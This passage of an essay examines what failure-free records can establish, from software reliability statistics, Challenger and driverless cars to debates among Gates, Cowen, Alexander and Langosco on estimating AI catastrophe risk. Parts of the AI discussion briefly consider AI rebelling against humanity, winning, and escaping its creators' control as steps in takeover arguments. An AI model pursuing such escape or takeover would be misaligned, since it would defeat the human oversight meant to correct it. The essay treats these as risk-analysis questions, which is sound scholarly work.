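They also describe how such a claim was assessed at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that regulators licensed in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was backed up by a simpler hardware system. The software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts from the nuclear industry could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. They reviewed the safety of the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because they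 could make a stronger claim for the hardware. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the production process and an extensive analysis of the program. Engineers ran the long series of realistic tests that directly supported the figure only after the station was licensed.

The claim became supportable because the plant turned out to depend less on the software, not because new evidence had made the software look better. Relying less on a system is a legitimate response when its record is too short, but it requires a second system that doesn't fail for the same reasons.

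### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation requirements are much stricter. The American regulator's requirement for civil airliners, the one engineers quote most often, is fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. This figure is less extreme than it sounds because fleets are large. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. The figure officially excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treat the other risks numerically.

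They asked how much a test could establish if it had the best possible result, no failures. For simplicity, they assumed the test conditions were realistic.

They first assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown average rate λ per hour. A program doesn't wear out, and it fails the same way whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, but nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise. With a constant rate, the chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

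They then needed a prior for λ. For an observer who knows nothing about the program, they used a flat one, which treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior density of $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, which gives little weight to high failure rates. Averaging the chance of survival over that density gives the probability of a further *t* hours without failure:

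$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should be 99 per cent sure that the program will survive the next 10 hours, but only 50 per cent sure that it will survive another 1,000. The chance that it will survive another billion is about one in a million. The observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine, before the chance of surviving another billion reached 50 per cent.

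Under the flat prior, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as likely as a rate between 0 and 1, which nobody believes about a program that competent people wrote. Littlewood and Strigini chose it because another common way of representing ignorance gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures, but they call it rather unrealistic. They therefore also considered an observer with real prior beliefs, perhaps because of faith in the methods used to write the program.

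Suppose this observer sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the program has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer must have put that chance at 45.8 per cent before the test, and in another at 49.9 per cent. An observer who is confident after such a short test must therefore have been nearly as confident before it.

### Where a strong prior could come from

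A strong prior is reasonable when there are good grounds for it, as there often are in older branches of engineering. Engineers can design a bridge to carry far more than the expected load, so its behaviour under extreme stress indicates how it will behave under ordinary stress. Software rarely allows this inference, because its failures come from particular combinations of events and there is usually no single quantity, like weight, that an engineer can increase to get a safety margin.

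Littlewood and Strigini examined the other possible sources of evidence, including the developer's past success. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program *n* times out of *n*, and the observer initially knew nothing about how well it works, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent that the next program will not be reliable enough. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that all the projects were alike and that the earlier programs had been shown to meet the requirement.

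Debugging makes a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a command and control system. After the testers had seen 40 failures and tried to fix the cause of each, they could expect the program to run for about 289 units of time before the next one. Testing up to that point had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the expected time had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Returns diminish because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

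Engineers can also have separate teams write versions of the same program and have the versions vote on the output. In experiments, however, such versions failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are difficult for every team. Mathematical proofs can add confidence, but a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence supports a stronger claim, but Littlewood and Strigini judged that it would not bring engineers much closer to demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

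Littlewood and Strigini claim that even a developer who achieved such reliability could not know it before the system had been in service for a long time. They don't argue that such reliable systems cannot exist. The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, and people know this from the long service of very many switches.

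In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result without using priors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a slightly different requirement, no more than a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, and the systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

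Debugging the software until it meets the requirement would also take too long. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as the programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli estimated that, if progress continued at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. But they also found that testing can be practical for a system that rarely receives inputs. If it receives only one a month, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing takes about 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so this exception does not apply to aircraft.

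### Twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their argument and found its basic message still valid. They complained that some people cited it to defend existing practice in aviation, where regulators set a very low failure rate and then, because nobody can demonstrate that the software meets it, certify the software by checking that its developers followed good practice. Littlewood and Strigini had called that practice insufficient, and they still did.

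Others credited Littlewood and Strigini with saying that testing can never support a claim of a failure probability below some fixed limit, such as one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 demands. Both denied having said this, and thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a protection system with a few lines of code and to a national air traffic control network. The limit depends on the system, the evidence that people can collect about it, and what they already know about systems of that kind.

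By 2011, computing had become cheap enough for engineers to simulate far more operation than they could ever observe. If a simulated demand takes a tenth of a second, 4.6 million of them take about five days, and if none of them failed, the result would support a claim of less than one failure in a million demands at 99 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this is progress but add that other doubts then become more important, especially whether the test equipment and the oracle that judges the results are completely trustworthy. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions in which the software fails, running it for another month will not reduce that chance.

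If they rewrote the paper, they would mainly say more about how confident anyone can be in a claim. They also point out that good programming practice is evidence that a program has no faults at all, not that its failure rate is below some figure. A claim of perfection can be easier to support than a claim of a tiny failure rate, even though it sounds stronger. An engineer may know that a program has a simple task and a simple design, and that parts of it have been formally verified. Those facts are reasons to think that the programmers got it completely right, but not that it fails once in ten million demands rather than once in a million.

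A clean record can also be evidence that a program is perfect. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a program is perfect, and that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 demands. After 4,602 clean demands, the probability that it is perfect is about 92 per cent. But if an imperfect version would fail only once in a million demands, the probability stays at about 10 per cent, because almost any such program would have passed the same test. A clean record can therefore rule out most faults that cause frequent failures, but it leaves doubt about faults that rarely cause them.

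### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

Few experts can describe their prior in full. Asked about a protection system, an engineer might say only, "I am 99 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000." Bishop and colleagues developed a method that works from such a statement alone. The method, later called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the worst result.

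Before any testing, the worst case assigns the 99 per cent to a system that fails exactly once in 2,000 demands and the remaining 1 per cent to a system that fails every time, so the probability of failure on the next demand is about 1.05 per cent. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability falls to 0.057 per cent, since a system that always fails would have failed on the first demand. However long the failure-free record becomes, this figure never drops below 0.05 per cent (one in 2,000), because the engineer made no claim about lower failure rates. If the engineer also gives some probability to the system being perfect, the figure can keep falling towards zero.

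*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing this caution can require. An assessor who treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure to be 99 per cent sure that a program will handle the next 46 correctly. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities which that prior gives to three ranges of failure rate (below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000) needs 46,861. Moving the upper boundary from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 reduces the number to 39,294.

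So the figure of 4,602 depends heavily on a prior that few people would defend. Ten times as many demands may be too many, since hardly anybody holds the worst prior. Salako and Muhammad describe this kind of caution as relative, because the worst prior depends on the question, what the assessor is willing to assert, and the results so far.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All the calculations so far treat the trials as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens when the assessor isn't sure of this. Failures may come in clusters, as when a self-driving car makes one mistake after another in bad weather. Successes may also cluster, because the tests all happen to be easy or because an error in the oracle that judges them hides failures. Salako and Zhao found that, with such doubts, the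 lowest confidence that the evidence justifies can rise at first and then fall as the record without failures grows.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why. A system is required to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the system is good and fails only once in 100,000 demands, and a 20 per cent chance that it is bad and fails once in 10,000. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the system is bad and the tests are flawed, so that it will pass however many are run. The middle column of the table gives the assessor's confidence that the system is good. The last column repeats the calculation for an assessor who thinks a good system would have no faults at all.

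| Clean tests | Good system fails once in 100,000 | Good system never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 90% | 93% |
| 300,000 | 43% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | under 0.1% | 94% |

Clean tests soon make it unlikely that sound tests are being run on a bad system. But even a better system should have failed about ten times in a million tests, so if all million are clean, the only explanation left is that the tests are worthless. If the system may be perfect, a million clean tests are no longer surprising, and confidence in it levels off at about 94 per cent. It can't go higher because a perfect system and a test that always passes produce the same results.

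This is a worst case, not a reason to distrust every long record without failures. An assessor who also allowed for systems that fail once in ten million demands would see a much smaller drop. But the result does establish that at some point more of the same testing stops helping, and the assessor should spend the money on checking the tests instead. Salako and Zhao even find cases in which a few failures leave the assessor more confident than none would have, because the failures show that the tests can detect them. After each failure, however, the system must pass many more tests.

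### Challenger's O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas had escaped through it. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely.

Even if those flights had been perfect trials, 24 successes would leave a failure rate of up to 12 per cent plausible. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. The record therefore favoured the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of only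 about 1.3, which is too small to settle the disagreement.

The record was also less clean than it looked. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on several earlier flights, and NASA had kept flying, partly because the shuttle had survived the damage before. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. In one case the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the designers didn't understand the joint.

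The commission compared the damage with the temperature of the joints. Of the 20 flights at 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19°C) or above, three had O-ring damage. All four flights at 63 degrees (17°C) or below had it. Only seven of the 24 flights therefore tested whether a damaged ring would hold, and seven successes leave a failure rate of up to 35 per cent plausible. Four of the seven were cold launches, and four successes leave a rate of up to 53 per cent plausible. The coldest of these was at 53 degrees (12°C). No trial had taken place at about 36 degrees (2°C), the air temperature on the morning of Challenger's launch.

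When people cite a record, they choose what to count, and the largest number is usually the least relevant. The 24 flights were successful, but most had little bearing on whether the joint would hold on a freezing morning.

### Near misses

The erosion was a near miss, an event in which harm was possible but did not happen. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, reports experiments on how people respond to such events. In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission whose decisions were the same in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as well when the mission escaped disaster only by luck as when it simply succeeded, and much better than when it failed.

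In another experiment, participants directing a Mars rover had to decide whether to drive through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to take the risk than those who weren't told this, although both groups were given the same probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimate of its probability. The rover's record would have been a reason to drive if participants had doubted the probability they were given, but they had been told to accept it.

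Whether a near miss is good or bad news depends on what people believed before it. An engineer who thought hot gas could never reach the shuttle's O-rings should have been alarmed to find one eroded, while an engineer who knew about the erosion and feared it would destroy the shuttle every time should have been somewhat relieved when it did not. NASA's designers started out closer to the first position, so the first damaged ring should have made them more worried, even though the shuttle returned safely. The foam that struck shuttles on many flights before the loss of Columbia in 2003 raised the same problem.

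### Driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars can build up a record much faster than NASA could, because every mile is a trial. But deaths are rare per mile. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses the 2013 American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and Salako and Zhao take their figure from it. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death, to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

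Once deaths occur, developers need even more test miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent requires nearly 100 deaths, which at the human rate means about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into use. Developers cannot avoid this problem by arguing that the software might be perfect. Salako and Zhao point out that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, since it relies on imperfect machine learning to do a complicated job.

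The fleets have since become much larger than 100 cars. Waymo, the American operator, reported about 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with roughly 80 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury than it would expect from human drivers in the same cities. Injuries are common enough for that distance to support a real comparison, although Waymo made the comparison itself. But at the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.4 deaths over the same distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had about a one-in-four chance of having none. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would therefore have been weak evidence that the cars were less deadly. It is reasonable to expect cars that cause far fewer injuries to cause fewer deaths too, but this assumes that deaths fall along with injuries, and software might fail rarely but badly in situations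 that people handle well.

The miles must also resemble the driving that people draw conclusions about. A record from warm, well-mapped cities is good evidence about driving in those cities but much weaker evidence about driving on a snowy mountain road, just as the shuttle's warm launches were weak evidence about a cold one.

The car also changes as its developers update the software. They may never reach 275 million miles unless they include those driven before the latest update, which means assuming that no update has made the car more dangerous. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure has been fixed, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to follow the usual instinct and restart the count. With the flat prior, one failure then raises the requirement from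 4,602 demands to 9,229.

But this is cautious only if the fix did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. How much of the old record still counts after an update depends on what the update changed. Nearly all of the old miles should still count after a change to the back-seat screen, but many of them may not after a change to how the car decides when to brake.

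## What can be inferred from earlier technologies

A wholly new technology has no record of its own, so people who want to judge it in advance have to use the records of other technologies. A software update to a driverless car is different because it changes one part of a machine that already has a long record. Whether comparing technologies works depends on how similar they are and how people chose which ones to compare.

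### Gates's argument from precedent

In July 2023 the co-founder of Microsoft, Bill Gates, in *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, used the records of cars, personal computers and the Internet. With its premises written out, his argument runs:

1. Earlier innovations brought new threats.
2. People brought those threats under control, with measures such as speed limits and safety standards, and ended up better off.
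3. AI resembles those innovations in the ways that made control possible.
4. Therefore people can control the threats from AI.

Gates supported the third premise with comparisons. He likened 2023 to the time before speed limits and seat belts, and pointed out that schools had coped with pocket calculators. He expected AI to change work as much as the personal computer had, but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution.

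Gates's conclusion is narrower than his essay's title. He discussed deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and schoolwork. He set aside any future AI that could learn any subject or task, which is the kind that people who fear a catastrophe usually have in mind. He also wrote that people can manage the risks if they move fast, which is weaker than saying they will. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe is applying it to a question Gates left out.

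For the harms he did discuss, precedent is reasonable evidence, because people can recover from their mistakes. Email users fell for scams for years before most of them learned to be cautious. Learning to manage the risks of cars took much longer. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and road accidents still kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Over decades of trial and error, people reduced the harm from cars to a level they were willing to tolerate. That record provides little evidence about a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

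One of Gates's precedents does concern a catastrophe. He credited the treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons with preventing an all-out nuclear war. By 2023 the world had gone 78 years without a nuclear attack. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with an annual chance of attack of nearly 4 per cent, and we can't tell from it whether the absence of attacks was due to the treaties, deterrence or luck.

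By August 2026, Gates had largely given up the third premise. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), he called for a plan to ensure that the good outweighs the bad. In an abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, he calls analogies with past innovations "misleading" because the move from farm work to office work took generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI is spreading quickly and can replace that thought. He told a reporter that the current course had "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (Axios, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). In another interview, he complained that the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution, such as an AI escaping its creators' control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*,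 2026).

Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, answered that people who invent the future generally fail to predict it. If so, that counts against Gates's optimism in 2023 as much as his alarm in 2026. His reasons for changing his mind, which concern speed and the replacement of human thought, matter more than the change itself. They are strongest for jobs, the main subject of his new essay.

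Gates still uses some precedents. Axios reports that he wants an international body with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation. An old institution can be a good model for a new one even if its existence is poor evidence that governments will build the new one in time.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Four months before Gates's first essay, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) drew a bolder conclusion from older precedents. Nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either, including the people who predict that it will kill everyone. He recommends "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely.

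He also has an explanation for why careful people talk themselves into expecting doom. Destruction is easier than creation, and easier to describe. It takes one sentence to say how a society might end, but nobody can describe in detail how a transformed society would function. Someone who reasons about the future from scratch will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they continue, and will mistake the detail of their story for knowledge.

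Cowen thinks societies gained by going ahead with such technologies. He grants that printing helped cause the wars of religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He also argues that the long period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending anyway, so a country that holds back will face the upheaval without the benefits, perhaps with China in the lead. He therefore favours going ahead with AI while people work on making it safe, and he has funded some of that work himself.

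Cowen's argument is better than "nobody has proved that AI is dangerous". Much of it concerns what to do under uncertainty, and he expects a great deal of disruption. But he applies his agnosticism unevenly. He says nobody can foresee the future, yet he predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation will fail.

### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he too thought things would probably turn out well, but he objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to think so.

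He had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considered three. Cowen might mean that things very rarely threaten to kill all of humanity, so people should stay with a very low base rate unless there are strong arguments against it. Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of a great many possible outcomes, or that people should assign a scenario zero probability until somebody proves it.

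Alexander objects that a lack of evidence for a danger does not show that the danger is absent. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he recalls, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. The objection is right, but it hardly applies to Cowen, who calls extinction a "distant possibility" and so does not rule it out. Alexander's better point is that this phrase could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, and people would be wise to act very differently on the two figures.

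Scott Alexander challenges the argument that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity because the base rate of such catastrophes is low. He imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, with nobody knowing what it will do. No starship has ever killed humanity, but none has ever come, so the lack of past disasters is no evidence that this one is safe. Cowen could fairly reply that AI, unlike a starship, is a human invention, and that human inventions do have a record. He would then have to defend using that record to judge AI.

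### Rival base rates

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Any new case belongs to many such classes. For example, an old dam built on clay whose operator has repeatedly postponed repairs belongs to the classes of all dams, old dams, dams on clay, and dams with postponed repairs. The failure rate may be different in each class.

Alexander shows that estimates of the base rate can differ widely depending on which past events are used for comparison. One person might say that none of the hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed humanity, so the base rate is about zero. Another might say that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution and wiped it out every time, so the base rate is about 100 per cent. Readers of the forum LessWrong call this kind of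 exchange "reference class tennis".

Averaging the two produces an estimate that comes entirely from the judgement about which class fits better. For example, giving 90 per cent of the weight to inventions and 10 per cent to species produces a risk of about 10 per cent, which is just the weight given to species.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. This works for insurance, where even a narrow class such as 40-year-old smokers contains many thousands of people. For AI, the broad classes contain cases that hardly resemble it, and the narrow class of machines more intelligent than people has no members yet.

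Both proposed classes have problems. Most of the hundred inventions, such as the plough and the sewing machine, could not have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about an invention that might be able to. As for the other class, fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* lived in the same part of Africa for several hundred thousand years, which doesn't look like a swift extermination. *Homo habilis* also did not design its successor and couldn't test it or switch it off. Alexander doesn't defend the comparison, and uses it only to show that Cowen should give a reason for preferring another.

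A commenter on an essay discussed below proposes a comparison with technologies that people make for economic benefit. According to the commenter, nearly all of these turned out somewhere between somewhat fine and very good, with rare exceptions such as leaded petrol, and nuclear weapons don't count because their inventors meant them to kill. The reasoning is partly sensible, since a company that wants customers has a motive to make its product safe. But the motive is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, or arrives after the company has made its money. Excluding nuclear weapons also removes the clearest example of an invention that could cause a global catastrophe, even though armies use AI too.

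### How many outcomes there are

Cowen writes that extinction is a distant possibility "just like every other future". Alexander reads this as an argument that counts possible futures and gives each the same probability, so if there are a hundred and extinction is one of them, it has a probability of 1 per cent.

The aliens in the starship might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium, convert people to their religion, settle on Venus or kill everyone. If the list has a hundred such possibilities and each is treated as equally likely, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1 per cent. Adding another hundred harmless possibilities halves that chance. One of Alexander's possibilities is a religion that obliges the aliens to give gingerbread cookies to one civilisation every 555 galactic years, and it would be absurd if inventing it made the Earth safer.

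Such counting relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another. It works for dice because a die's six faces are symmetrical. A technology's possible futures have no natural division like this, so a pessimist could split "the aliens kill everyone" into death by heat, disease, accident and so on, until the harmful outcomes outnumbered the harmless ones.

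Using numbers instead of stories doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an engineer knows only that the average time between failures for a new type of dam is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 years. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that the average is more than 500 years. She could equally well describe her ignorance by the yearly failure rate, which lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1. If she treats every rate in that range as equally likely, the chance that it is below 1 in 500, which is equivalent to an average of more than 500 years, is only 0.1 per cent.

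Alexander makes a version of this mistake himself. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That may work for a single meaningless sentence, but someone equally ignorant about the starship could not give 50 per cent each to "the aliens will kill us", "the aliens will enrich us" and "the aliens will ignore us", because the total would be 150 per cent. He doesn't use the rule for his own figure for AI, which he says comes from thinking about the question at length.

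Cowen is right that any specific story is improbable, whether it ends well or badly, because each added detail also has to come true. But the probability of extinction is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories that end in extinction. If there were 200 separate ways for a technology to kill everyone, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the total would be 20 per cent, even though each one alone would be a distant possibility.

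### What survives of Cowen's case

His warning about the pull of detailed stories is sound, because a vivid scenario is weak evidence when people could have written one for a harmless technology too. Suppose a determined pessimist could construct a persuasive story of doom for every dangerous technology and for nine out of ten harmless ones. Hearing such a story should then raise a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe only to about 11 per cent. The warning does not help in choosing the initial 10 per cent, however, so someone who accepts it still has to find a prior.

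Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible also holds up, and Alexander hardly addresses it. If a country faces upheaval whatever it does, it should compare the available courses of action, and refusing a risky technology may be riskier than accepting it. But that comparison also needs rough probabilities. Even if accepting the technology is the best option, that doesn't make the risk manageable, just as an operation can still be dangerous when a patient is right to accept it.

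In May 2023 Cowen returned to the subject on an economics podcast. According to the episode description he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to avert a risk that is far from certain. This position is more defensible than the claim that all futures are equally distant, because it concerns who should have to supply the evidence before governments act.

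### Default success and default failure

Alexander shows that uncertainty is no reason for optimism. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) addresses whether uncertainty can be a reason for pessimism. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly any intellectual task that people can.

Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes default-success situations from default-failure situations. In a default-success situation, accidents are rare and usually require several independent things to go wrong at once, as in modern aviation after decades of engineering. In a default-failure situation, failure is normal. When Langosco writes an unfamiliar kind of program, it usually crashes the first time, and even without the bug responsible, another would have crashed it. He says default failure occurs when people do something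 for the first time, as with a test rocket, and when a competent adversary is trying to break the system, as in computer security. He thinks building AGI may involve both conditions.

Langosco then imagines an argument between Alice, who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, and Bob, who tells her that the future is hard to predict and that she should lower her estimate. Langosco thinks they may be equally uncertain. They disagree about what happens if Alice's picture of the future is wrong.

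A little algebra brings this out. Let *m* be the probability that Alice's picture is wrong, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if it is. If her picture makes catastrophe 99 per cent likely, her overall estimate should be

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = (1-m)\times 0.99 + m\,r$$

Suppose Bob persuades Alice that she is as likely to be wrong as right. If her situation when wrong would resemble modern aviation, with *r* at 5 per cent, her estimate falls to 52 per cent. If it would resemble Langosco's first drafts, with *r* at 90 per cent, her estimate falls only to about 94 per cent. Similarly, a head of computer security who thinks a system is insecure has little reason to feel better when he learns that he doesn't understand it.

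Langosco doesn't claim to have shown that AI is a default-failure case. He asks optimists for concrete reasons, such as a way governments might agree to delay. He also accepts that someone whose model gives 99 per cent should usually lower that estimate somewhat because the model may be wrong.

He goes too far in saying that, because the baseline for a new technology is close to zero, an estimate of 90 per cent isn't much harder to reach than one of 10 per cent. How much harder it is depends on how close to zero the baseline is. From a baseline of 1 in 1,000, reaching 10 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111, and going from 10 to 90 per cent takes a further ratio of 81, which is nearly as much evidence again. The second step is small compared with the first only if the baseline is far lower, such as one in a million.

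A commenter, titotal, raised a different objection. For AI to destroy humanity, people have to build the systems, and the systems then have to rebel, win, and kill or enslave everyone. To be 90 per cent sure of the whole chain, one has to be about 97 per cent sure of each step, given the steps before it. Langosco at first replied that this held only if the steps were independent, but conceded the point after titotal gave the example of a triathlon. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of finishing the swim, a 96 per cent chance of then finishing the cycling and a 99 per cent chance of then finishing the run has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the race, even though a fit person is better at all three.

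They still disagreed about the steps. Langosco thought that an AI far more capable than humanity would almost certainly win if it rebelled, and was least sure whether people would build one in the next 30 years or so. Titotal thought that people were fairly likely to build one, but that it was extremely unlikely to win. This disagreement is more useful than Alice and Bob's because evidence about AI systems could settle parts of it.

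The chain is useful for finding such disagreements, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk when little is known about the steps. Someone who knows nothing about the four steps and gives each a 50 per cent chance will put the risk at about 6 per cent. Someone who instead assumes that survival requires researchers to solve four hard problems, and gives each a 50 per cent chance of being solved, will put it at about 94 per cent.

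Most technologies that are now safe by default were unsafe at first. Early aircraft crashed often, and designers learned from the crashes. The history of aviation is therefore good evidence that engineers can make frequent failures rare when each failure is small enough to recover from. Today's accident rate is a poor precedent for a first attempt at a new technology, because it reflects what designers learned from earlier crashes.

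### Technologies that dropped off the list

Defenders of new technologies often list old fears that now look silly. In a public debate in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun mentioned Socrates' objections to writing, the Catholic Church's objections to the printing press, and the fear that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe. People did hold these fears, but writing, books and trains are on the list because they turned out well. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter.

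Counting only the technologies still in use can make past warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose that experts gave serious warnings about 100 technologies, that 30 of the warnings were right, and that societies then gave up 25 of the 30 dangerous technologies. Someone who looks only at those still in use will find 75 that experts warned about, 70 of them harmless, and will conclude that 93 per cent of the warnings were false alarms, when the true figure is 70 per cent. Lists of past fears about transport, for example, rarely include hydrogen-filled passenger airships, because the fears were right and the airships are no longer used.

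Successful warnings also distort the historical record, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster may later look like a false alarm. Predictions of severe damage to the ozone layer could now be mistaken for false alarms because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. Similarly, the cars Gates cites are tolerably safe partly because early cars alarmed people. This supports his claim that control is possible, but not the idea that the alarm was unnecessary.

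Pessimists may also rely on a biased sample, one with too many disasters, because disasters are easier to remember than safe operation. Chernobyl and the *Titanic* are famous, while few people can name a reactor that ran for forty years without incident. To avoid bias in either direction, a researcher would have to list every technology that drew serious warnings in, say, the 1950s, using documents from the time, and only then find out what became of each. The results would give a usable estimate of how often such warnings are false alarms, though for ordinary harms rather than for extinction.

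### The anthropic shadow

With enough work, historians can recover abandoned technologies, but no one would be left to study a technology that killed everyone. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow". They wrote mainly about natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but the reasoning also applies to inventions.

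Suppose that in each age of the Earth's history a catastrophe strikes with probability *P*, and that if it strikes, observers survive with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain observers at the end of an age, the share in which the catastrophe struck is

$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

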